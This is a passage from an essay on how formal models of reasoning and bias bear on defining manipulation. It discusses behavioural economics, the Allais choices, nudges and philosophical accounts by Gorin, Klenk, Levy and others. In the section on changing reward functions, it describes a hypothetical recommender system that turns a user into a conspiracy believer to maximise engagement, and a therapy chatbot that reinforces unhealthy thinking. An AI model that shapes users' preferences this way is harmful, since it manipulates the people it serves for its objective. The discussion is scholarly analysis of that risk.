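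This approach is harder to apply to cravings than to dark rooms. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use causes a brain system that forecasts rewards to malfunction when the user sees something associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made around such cues and rely on choices made under other conditions. On this view, an advert showing a lit cigarette would make smokers' choices suspect. But the argument assumes that the system's function is to forecast rewards. If its function were to produce wants, the advert would have changed what the smoker wanted, and there would be no faulty forecast to correct. We therefore have to interpret the brain system correctly, as we did the number in Alice's program.

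Bernheim and Rangel object to asking a person which of her choices should count, because a choice between choices is just another choice, made under conditions of its own. Suppose someone would order a salad today for tomorrow's lunch, but would choose chips if she waited until tomorrow. She has to rank these two ways of choosing while lunch is still a day away. She therefore ranks them from the same distance at which she would choose the salad, so her ranking isn't impartial evidence of whether distance improves her judgement. Any further choice we used to justify the ranking would raise the same question.

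### What a rational donor's choices leave out

Choices may fail to show what is good for a person even if she never makes mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman who would be happiest with a painful early death if she had no way to avoid it. She would be less happy eating cake when she could have died, and least happy dying when she could have had cake. She therefore chooses cake whenever she has the choice. Asking her whether she wants the option of cake doesn't help, because the question itself gives her a way to avoid death. Her choices can't rule this possibility out, though we can dismiss it by common sense.

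Their more realistic example is a person who always shares when she can. She may give because she enjoys it or because she would feel guilty if she refused. Her motive matters when a charity collector stops her in the street, as some invented numbers show.

| What happens | Value if she enjoys giving | Value if she gives out of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks her | 0 | 0 |
| The collector asks, and she gives | 3 | −2 |
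| The collector asks, and she refuses | −1 | −5 |

She gives in both cases, and in both cases that is her best response to being asked. Yet the collector has made her 3 points better off in the first case and 2 points worse off in the second. An outcome test has to compare being asked with not being asked, and we can't make that comparison from what she does once asked. Watching whether she crosses the road to avoid collectors may not show this either. If she would feel just as guilty about crossing, she might never do it, even though she would be happier if the collector stayed at home. This gap matters in practice because appeals to guilt were among the cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted as manipulative in their study of Gemini.

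Kőszegi and Rabin still think that economists can identify mistakes if they make reasonable assumptions, such as that a person values money equally whichever way a coin lands. In one example, a person who has just seen three heads in a row is offered two bets on the next toss. One pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, and the other pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. She takes the first. If she values each dollar equally, she must think that the chance of tails is more than 53.8%, which is an instance of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due".

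Knowing a person's mistake helps reveal her tastes. Someone who wrongly believes that tails is due after three heads might prefer a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that she likes oranges more than apples, because she expects tails and so chooses four oranges over five apples. A casino that displayed recent results to encourage such bets would be exploiting a bias.

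They admit that a model of a fully rational person could reproduce all this, for example by assuming that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. The casino would then be giving her what she enjoys. They reject such a model because the gambler's fallacy lets us predict what she will do in new situations, whereas the rational model works only if we assume a new and odd taste each time. That is a good reason for a researcher who still has behaviour to predict, but it doesn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the person will do in every situation.

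Bernheim and Rangel, citing Kőszegi and Rabin, accept that it is often hard to find convincing preferences behind inconsistent choices. They therefore define welfare by choice itself, without relying on hidden preferences. They think researchers can sometimes work out what a mistaken person believed she was choosing, but that in most cases this is beyond present science. In a later paper, Bernheim says that measuring well-being directly also has serious conceptual difficulties.

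But Bernheim and Rangel can't avoid the kind of assumption Kőszegi and Rabin describe, because somebody has to decide whether the ticking clock belongs to d or is part of what the shop is selling. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for the buyer, but a clock that hurries the buyer would now hurry the planner instead. They accept that other analysts may draw this line differently.

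Kőszegi and Rabin also describe an experiment in which heroin addicts said how much they would pay to receive a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Those who were satiated when asked offered less than those who were craving, although the future situation was the same. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that the satiated addicts underestimated their future cravings. The difference shows that at least one of the two states distorts forecasts, but the same difference would appear if craving made addicts overestimate how much they would want the dose.

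### Is there a rational agent inside?

Robert Sugden, the economist who tested time-limited offers, criticises these attempts to correct people's choices more generally. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to reconstructing the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They call this *preference purification*, and argue that it implicitly divides a person into a rational agent and a psychological shell that traps it.

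We can read a planner-reward pair in the same way, with the reward function as the inner agent's wishes and the planner's biases as the shell. If we tried to remove the mattress buyer's shell by giving her perfect attention, memory and arithmetic, she would know exactly what missing the deadline would cost her. But she could not use these abilities to work out how much a missed bargain ought to bother her, or whether it should bother her equally with and without a ticking clock. If she has no settled preference about this, purification cannot recover one.

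Thoma (2020) calls this a powerful critique of what many recent proposals have in common. Others think it does not apply to the proposals it criticises. Replying to the philosopher Daniel Hausman's comment on their paper, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can then define purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were coherent, without imagining a better reasoner hidden inside her.

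This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there may be more than one way to make someone coherent. A buyer who compares when the deadline is in plain text but buys when it is on a clock could become consistent by always comparing or by always buying. The clock misled her if she really prefers to compare, but if she really prefers to buy, the plain text misled her by not making the deadline vivid enough. This criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel because they don't claim to know what she really prefers, but for the same reason they can't say which version of the page misled her.

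### Judging arguments about the Allais choices

Perhaps the buyer could settle this herself after thinking it over. Researchers have used a pair of decisions devised by the economist Maurice Allais to test how far people can judge their own rationality. In a lottery with 100 tickets, you will draw one at random. You first choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
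|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | Nothing | £1 million | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | £1 million | £5 million | £1 million | £5 million |
| 12 to 100 | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees a million, and then choose D. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cross out that row, the two decisions are identical. A standard axiom of rational choice says that we should ignore outcomes that are the same whatever we choose, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Writing u for the utility of each prize, choosing A over B implies

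$$0.11\,u(\text{£1m}) > 0.10\,u(\text{£5m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing D over C implies the opposite.

Choosing both A and D can still be rational if the person's reward function includes remorse. Someone who chose B and drew ticket 1 would have thrown away a certain million, and might never forgive herself. With D, she would probably have won nothing anyway, so she would have less to regret.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to judge arguments about these choices, and some of them changed their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply use a person's assessment of her own rationality, because that assessment depends on her history and on how others present the issue to her.

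That conclusion seems too quick, since changing your mind after hearing a good argument is part of reasoning well. However, the results do reveal a circularity. A person's revised judgement was supposed to help us distinguish persuasion from manipulation, but before relying on it, we already need to know whether the argument informed her or merely pressured her into agreeing.

In a 1981 article, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments can't show people's basic ability to reason to be faulty. He held that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular inferences, which philosophers and logicians organise into a system, so the standards describe the same ability the experiments test. He attributed wrong answers to lapses, a lack of training, or experimenters applying the wrong standard. If most people still preferred A and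 D after careful thought, Cohen's approach would count this against the axiom.

One difficulty is that some people think carefully and still believe that tails is due after three heads. Cohen could reply that they also accept that coins have no memory, and that further reflection would lead them to give up the belief that tails is due. But then the standard is what people would think after enough of the right kind of reflection, and somebody has to specify how much is enough and which kind is right. His argument also does little to excuse manipulation, because a shop that relied on its customers' lapses would still be exploiting them even if they were perfectly able to reason well.

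### When the influence changes the judge

A person's considered judgement is even harder to use when the influence has changed the standard by which she judges. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. At first, Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. If he does become one, he always wants to see it, even if he were later to stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, because no way of treating Bob is best by both standards.

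Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. He rates the first conspiracy video −100 and each later one 100. Three videos therefore total 100, and over any period longer than two steps the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have essentially this objective.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences removes the system's incentive to convert Bob. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories for as long as it could. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

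Asking the person afterwards whether he is glad doesn't work either, because Bob would approve of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues contrast him with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. Derek's AI assistant could motivate him, and he would want it to, but he would dislike the life once he was living it. If we relied on later judgements, we would excuse the system that converted Bob and blame the assistant that helped Derek do what he had always wanted.

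Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. Some encourage influence that seems objectionable, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

Most of us would say that Bob's later judgement shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system played Bob operas, which he had always despised and had no wish to enjoy, and he came to love them. Many people would call this an education. One difference is that conspiracy theories are usually false, but the model can't represent this separately because it puts everything that affects Bob's evaluations, including his beliefs, preferences and emotions,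 into a single "cognitive state". A model that separated beliefs from preferences could at least show whether Bob's tastes had changed or he had been misinformed.

### Rationality as a social norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people learn their judgements of what is reasonable from their communities. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a large language model continues a text, rather than by maximising a reward. They implicitly ask, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

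A norm, in their sense, is a pattern of behaviour that a community conventionally encourages or discourages, with anything from a frown to a prison sentence. *Epistemic norms* are norms of reasoning that determine which arguments and evidence a community accepts. To be rational is to think and act in line with the epistemic norms of one's culture and situation. One such norm, which economists and engineers learn in training, is to list the options and choose the one with the best expected consequences. An economics paper that breaks the axioms of expected utility is likely to be rejected.

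Leibo and colleagues contrast this with the Hadza, whose bow makers make effective bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs. When researchers asked them to justify their choices, most said something like "it is the Hadza way". They probably don't decide by solving an optimisation problem, though an outside observer could describe them as doing so.

The theory also casts doubt on the idea that more deliberation brings out a person's better judgement. Leibo and colleagues discuss experiments in which people interpreted a misleading data table. When the table was about gun control, people who were good with numbers could use their skill to explain away results their political side disliked. If deliberation is only a longer chain of learned steps, political identity can influence it too. This counts against giving extra weight to decisions made after long deliberation, as Zhi-Xuan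 and colleagues propose, at least when the subject is politically charged.

Leibo and colleagues claim that Occam's razor favours their theory over reward-based theories because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. This is doubtful, because the theory's single mechanism is a network that has learned a whole culture, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, everything it has learned would count towards its complexity. The theory also risks being able to explain any choice after the fact, since the network can learn to complete any pattern.

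In this theory, preferences are themselves products of pattern completion, so there is no planner and reward function to separate. A way of deciding counts as reasoning if other members of the person's community accept it as a justification, and as a bias if they criticise it. Buying before the clock runs out might seem shrewd to bargain hunters and careless to consumer advisers. Researchers could observe what each group praises and criticises instead of deciding for themselves what is rational. The theory also suggests that people so often agree about one another's mistakes because they learned the same norms.

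But most people belong to several communities. After his conversion, Bob may join an online forum where everyone reasons as he now does. He is then rational by the forum's norms but not by his old friends' norms. The theory describes this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Leibo and colleagues note that some communities, such as scientists, have norms that rely on feedback from the physical world, which gives us a reason to trust the scientists over the forum about matters of fact. But that feedback doesn't help us decide how much a missed bargain should bother someone.

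A large enough platform might also be able to change the norms themselves. If its users came to admire quick purchases and laugh at people who stop to compare, the hasty mattress buyer would be reasoning well by their standards. A definition of manipulation that relied on those standards would no longer cover the timer that hurried her.

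## How the models' verdicts compare with philosophical criteria

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation on examples that people already have opinions about, and we can test human models the same way. The table lists five examples from the philosophical literature. The three middle columns show when the person's response counts as reasoning and when it counts as bias under each model. The last column shows which readings of "bypassing reason" cover the influence.

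### Five cases

| Influence | Boltzmann-rational choice | Bayesian updating | Resource rationality | Does it bypass reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate | Bias only if the modeller adds a bias term and ties utility to outcomes | Bias, unless the wording reveals the surgeon's opinion | Reasoning, if surgeons' emphasis is usually a good guide | Yes, if hidden or non-rational influence is enough |
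| A graphic smoking warning gives no new facts | Reasoning if the picture raises β, bias if it adds a push against smoking | Bias, unless the smoker had given known facts too little weight | Reasoning, if it saves her the effort of recalling a risk she knows about | Yes, if non-rational influence is enough |
| A shopper takes a friend's word without checking | Reasoning | Reasoning, if her trust matches the friend's reliability | Reasoning, if checking would cost more than it saved | Yes, if reason means conscious deliberation |
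| A candidate dresses up for an interview | Reasoning | Reasoning, if the interviewer's opinion rises only slightly | Reasoning, if no better evidence is available as cheaply | Yes, if non-rational influence is enough |
| A teenager smokes because her friends would disapprove if she refused | Reasoning, if disapproval is a cost to her | Reasoning, if she predicts their reaction correctly | Reasoning, if disapproval is a cost to her | No, unless fear of disapproval counts as non-rational |

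Nearly every entry depends on a condition, and many of these conditions are about the modeller's assumptions rather than the person's observable behaviour.

The Boltzmann model can't classify the survival framing until the modeller has decided whether a description can carry utility, as the surgery example showed. In the Bayesian model, the verdict depends on what the patient treats as evidence. "Ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die" state the same fact, but she may learn something from the surgeon's choice of wording. Suppose surgeons quote the survival rate 80% of the time when they favour an operation and 40% of the time when they don't. Hearing the survival rate then doubles the odds that her surgeon is in favour. If she began with even odds, the probability rises to 67%, whereas hearing the death rate would have lowered it to 25%. Both changes follow Bayes' rule, and a surgeon's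 opinion is a good reason to accept or refuse an operation. A modeller who leaves that opinion out of the model has to call the same response a bias.

To judge the graphic warning, we need to know how well the smoker had used what she already knew. Suppose she started with odds of 1 to 9 that smoking would make her seriously ill, and what she has read since should multiply those odds by 9. Bayes' rule then gives a risk of 50%. If she gave the evidence only half its proper weight (a *c* of 0.5 in Grether's rule), she puts the risk at 25%. A picture that moves her to 50% leaves her with the right belief, although it tells her nothing new. If it moves her to 80% instead, she goes from underestimating the risk to overestimating it.

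The models' verdicts on trust in testimony are the most consistent with one another and the least consistent with the bypassing criterion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that people often accept testimony at face value because they think well of the source. This bypasses conscious deliberation, yet it is unlikely to be manipulation. A resource-rational model explains why such trust can be sensible. Suppose a shopper's friend is right about mattresses 95% of the time, a mistake costs £100, and checking costs £10 in time and effort. Checking would prevent an average loss of £5, which is less than it costs. If the friend were right only 80% of the time, checking would prevent an average loss of £20 and would be worth doing.

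What the influencer does may have little effect on the verdict, as dressing up for an interview shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that smart clothes on one occasion are little if any evidence of what someone is like from day to day. Suppose 95% of conscientious candidates and 85% of the others dress up. An interviewer who starts with even odds should then put the chance that a candidate is conscientious at 53% if he wears a suit and 25% if he doesn't, so the suit mainly prevents a bad impression. An interviewer who moves to 53% reasons well, while one who moves to 70% overreacts. But the candidate wore the same suit to both interviews, so it would be odd to say that he manipulated only the second interviewer.

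### Why peer pressure looks rational

Suppose a teenager would rather not smoke. Smoking is worth −2 to her and refusing is worth 0, so with β at 1 she would smoke 11.9% of the time if her friends left her alone. Her friends then make it clear that they will think less of her if she refuses, which lowers the value of refusing to −5. Smoking is still worth −2, so she now smokes 95.3% of the time.

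None of the three models detects an error in this case of peer pressure. Her β is the same as before, and she usually picks the better of her two options. She has no false belief, because her friends mean what they say. Further thought wouldn't improve her choice either. But many philosophers call peer pressure manipulation, and Klenk lists it among the cases that the bypassing criterion misses.

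A modeller could get the expected verdict by leaving disapproval out of the utility function. Giving in would then be a mistake with a regret of 2. But people care what their friends think, and often they should. Under a model that ignored disapproval, a man who apologises to save a friendship would also be making a mistake.

Another test is to compare the teenager's situation with what it would have been without the pressure. Her regret is zero when she gives in, because smoking is now her best option, but she is 2 points worse off than if her friends had said nothing. This test flags the friends, but it would also flag a robber who demands her wallet or a landlord who raises her rent, because it picks out anyone who makes her options worse, whether or not they manipulate her.

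Some philosophers accept that pressure can be manipulation without any fault in the person's reasoning. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he could still say no. They place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion. The Boltzmann model can represent pressure as a penalty for refusing, but it has no natural point at which manipulation starts or turns into coercion. For the teenager, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 makes smoking steadily more likely, and at 2 she is equally likely to smoke or refuse.

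Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" is his attempt to bring pressure and trickery under one definition of manipulation. Trickery gives someone a faulty mental state, while manipulative pressure makes her choose *akratically*, or against her own better judgement. Hyperbolic discounting is one way to model such a choice. Suppose disapproval would do the teenager 3 units of harm now, and smoking would do her 10 in nine years. With a discount rate k of 1 per year, the later harm feels like 10/(1 + 9), or 1, so she smokes. Without the discount, smoking is 7 units worse than refusing. If disapproval would do her 12 units of harm, however, giving in would not be a mistake even without the discount, and the pressure would not be manipulation on Noggle's account. To apply the account, a modeller therefore has to treat her impatience as a bias and her wish for approval as a preference. The encyclopedia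 entry leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing.

### Objections to bypassing reason as a definition

If manipulation is defined as bypassing reason, a strict reading of that definition excludes many ordinary tactics, such as peer pressure. The encyclopedia entry opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, nag her, sulk, make her feel guilty or lead her to doubt her own judgement. None of these tactics is manipulation on the strict reading, because none cuts out her deliberation as completely as hypnosis supposedly does.

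Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers misdirection and gaslighting but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. It also leaves out Klenk's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work on buyers who know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk objects on moral grounds too, arguing that if manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, which encourages regulators to train potential victims to spot manipulation when they should be restraining manipulators.

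If any non-rational influence is enough, the definition condemns the graphic warning and the interview suit. It also condemns many appeals to the Golden Rule, which rely on people imagining how it would feel to have their planned action done to them. We could avoid this by counting some emotions as part of reason, but then we would have to decide which appeals to emotion are reasonable, which is almost the question the definition was supposed to answer. A modeller who moves a person's fear from the bias term to the utility function faces the same problem, because the algebra doesn't show how much fear is appropriate.

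Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that more careful versions of the idea fail too. On these versions, a manipulator either bypasses a person's rational capacities or subverts them. A manipulator can subvert them by interfering directly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law, or by exploiting a weakness that is already there. Gorin imagines a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he considers futile and does not intend to provide. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it.

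We could cover this case by saying that a manipulator stops a person's rational capacities from serving their purpose. If that purpose is to serve the person's own aims, the doctor subverted them, because the patient wanted every chance of better health. In the formal vocabulary, refusing the treatment gives her high regret by her own reward function. Gorin objects that a doctor might use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient choose what she would choose on reflection. He considers this manipulation, but not wrong. He also describes a man hoping for an inheritance who uses honest arguments to destroy the religious belief that gives his cousin a reason to live. The cousin's response is consistent with his other beliefs.

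We might instead say that the purpose of the rational capacities is to guide people by the actual reasons, whatever they currently believe or want. On this view, the cousin goes wrong because he acts on a bad reason. But Gorin argues that manipulators can use good reasons as well. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you excellent advice, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he manipulated you into trusting him, although everything he told you was true and you had good reason to trust him.

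A defender of the bypassing criterion could reply that the adviser prepared to manipulate you but never did, or that his plan was a relevant fact he kept from you. Gorin anticipates the second reply and answers that the plan gives you no reason to withhold your trust, because the lie never comes. His example at least shows that some judgements about manipulation concern the influencer's plans. A model that contains only you can't represent those plans, however accurately it describes your reasoning.

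### Accounts based on responding to reasons

Several philosophers have replaced bypassing with a poor connection between an influence and reasons. In a later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the person's rationality works normally. To express this, we would have to model how the influencer chooses what to say. One possible reconstruction is that an influencer fails to track reasons if

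$$P(m \mid \text{good reason}, e) = P(m \mid \text{bad reason}, e)$$

Here m is a message and e is how effective the influencer expects it to be. The equation means that, among equally effective messages, he is no more likely to send one that gives the listener a good reason than one that gives a bad reason. The adviser who is preparing his lie satisfies the equation if he would have given bad advice whenever it would have won him as much trust.

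We could test an AI system for this by giving it pairs of equally effective messages and seeing which it prefers. The test would not require a model of how any particular user decides, but someone would still have to judge which messages give good reasons and estimate how effective each message is.

Klenk defends a similar view that doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons. An automated system is judged by what its method is for, so a recommender that offers the next video because the offer keeps people watching functions manipulatively even if no employee meant to mislead anyone. Klenk also mentions software that tests several web page designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That design may trick customers even though the page's owner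 never thought about how it works.

Jason Hanna, also quoted in the encyclopedia, suggests that at least some types of manipulation involve the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. A model for this account needs to classify the means and to measure the quality of deliberation separately from the result. The Bayesian model measures that quality by the distance between a person's belief and the correct posterior. By that measure, a graphic warning that moves the smoker from 25% to 50% improves her deliberation, so it isn't manipulation in Hanna's sense. The depressed patient is harder to classify because the framing may have either improved her deliberation or replaced it.

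Massimo Renzo goes further, arguing that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. The manipulator tries to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Suppose surgery is best for a patient, but she chooses it only because the surgeon used a reassuring phrase. She makes the same choice as a patient who weighed the risks properly. A planner-reward pair predicts that choice but doesn't show which consideration moved her. To express Renzo's view, the model would need to record how she reached her decision, as the two poker programs did for Alice, and to identify which ways of reaching it count as responding to good reasons.

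Renzo's and Hanna's accounts also require intention, which matters for the defence that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, so some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulation. The entry's counterexample is a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. A model of the patient can't capture this difference because it predicts the same response whether the wording is deliberate or accidental.

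### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

Nudges steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any option. Levy (2019) argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. A default or a choice of words often works as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation can be rational. Levy therefore disagrees with critics of nudges, who often say that nudges bypass reasoning, and with the many defenders who accept this but reply that such influence is inevitable.

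Levy applies this to an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient. When they had to decide whether to order a scan, 54% ordered it. When they read that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters attributed the difference to a bias towards leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. Levy's model therefore includes the opinions of qualified colleagues as evidence, while the experimenters' model includes only clinical information.

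Tired or distracted people are more easily influenced by defaults and wording, which many researchers take as a sign that this influence is not rational. Levy thinks it may be sensible to rely more on others when we are less able to judge for ourselves. He accepts that such reliance sometimes leads to mistakes. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, although the order is usually alphabetical or random. He doesn't think this makes such reliance irrational, because following an apparent recommendation usually works.

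To express Levy's account, a human model would have to include each mechanism's purpose and the conditions in which it works well. The resource-rational model already contains something similar, since a habit is judged by the situations a person normally meets. But a mechanism can serve its purpose and still mislead someone. Suppose a hospital tells all its surgeons to quote survival rates because operations bring in money. The wording no longer reveals anything about a surgeon's opinion, but a patient who doesn't know about the rule still raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. Her reasoning would have been correct before the rule, and the hospital now profits from it. Parmer (2023) identifies this danger in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. Because people can reason well while someone nudges them, a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's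 own ends.

The doctor with the 90-year-old patient is an awkward case for the idea of implicit recommendations. His wording correctly revealed that he opposed the treatment, but it led her to think he was worried about the risk to her, when he was thinking of scarce resources and how long she had left to live. A Bayesian model would detect this misunderstanding only if it included her beliefs about his motives.

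Levy thinks that bad defaults and misleading frames, which give people bad reasons, undermine autonomy in much the way that lies do. But he defends "nudges to reason", which *Nudges in a post-truth world* defines as nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence. In the smoker's case, such a nudge would move c from 0.5 towards 1. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that these nudges respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

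Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, also objects to justifying nudges by people's lack of rationality, though not to nudging itself. He thinks this justification blames individual minds for problems that institutions cause when they steer people to take advantage of them. The hospital example supports him, because a model that represents only the errors in the patient's reasoning would leave out the rule that misled her.

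### Do verdicts of manipulation depend on the model?

These cases bear on a general argument about formal definitions:

1. A formal definition of manipulation as bypassing reason or exploiting bias needs a dividing line between reasoning and bias.
2. A person's behaviour doesn't determine where that line falls.
3. Something other than her behaviour therefore has to determine it.
4. What the definition counts as manipulation therefore depends on whatever determines the line.

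It seems hard to deny that definitions of this kind need a dividing line, but other definitions may not. Klenk's account depends on how the influencer chose a method, though it still needs some idea of what it means to reveal a reason. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, which replaces the psychological line with a moral one that may be no easier to draw. Cohen suspects in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) that perhaps no definition can capture manipulation. Anne Barnhill, among others, thinks we can do without a definition for many purposes. She recommends identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A ban on false countdown timers works in roughly this way, so the argument for a dividing line doesn't apply to it.

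The impossibility theorems show that behaviour alone cannot settle where the line between reasoning and bias falls if we assume nothing else. With ordinary assumptions, behaviour can narrow the possibilities. For example, a researcher could tell patients that a computer had randomly chosen whether to use the wording "90% survive" or "10% die". If the framing effect disappeared, that would suggest patients had been treating the wording as a recommendation. If it remained, they might have a bias, or they might be following a habit that usually serves them well. Knowing more about the mental process would help to tell these apart, but according to *Mechanistic explanations and the ethics of nudging* (Calboli and Fano, 2022), nobody has yet explained the mechanisms by which nudges work.

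Although something else must determine the line, a modeller can't put it just anywhere, because shared human judgement rules out many models. Hardly anyone would accept a model in which trusting a reliable friend is a bias, or one in which people enjoy whatever a manipulator makes them do. We could go further and choose the model whose verdicts best match people's judgements about manipulation. Peer pressure makes this difficult. Many people are confident that it is manipulative, but their confidence doesn't seem to depend on whether they think giving in is irrational. If we moved the line to make giving in a bias, we would get the wrong answer about the man who apologises to save a friendship. Judgements about manipulation may also be too unreliable to fit a model to. In the Gemini study, experts and laypeople barely agreed on hard cases, even though they had the same written definitions.

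Although the verdict can depend on where the line is drawn, in many cases every plausible line gives the same answer. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays out if a traveller dies in a terrorist attack, and a cheaper one that pays the same amount if she dies for any reason. If most customers buy the dearer policy because the word "terrorist" frightens them, they are paying more for less cover. Random error can't explain why most of them do this, no coherent set of probabilities justifies it, and comparing the two policies takes almost no effort. A modeller could still suppose that customers enjoy owning a policy with that word in it, but a mistake is far more plausible. The line's position matters most when reasoning and bias are both believable explanations, as with the surgeon's choice of words.

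Accounts based on responding to reasons share this problem with mathematical models, because they also have to specify which reasons they mean. In Gorin's medical example, if the patient's reasons depend on her own aims, the doctor led her away from what she had reason to do. If they depend on what is really worth doing, and the treatment was futile, he led her towards the right choice. Whether he subverted her rational capacities therefore depends on the notion of reasons, just as her regret depends on the reward function. Renzo could call the influence manipulative either way, because the patient refused the treatment out of a fear of the risk, and the wording had exaggerated that fear. But he would still need a standard for how much the risk should have worried her.
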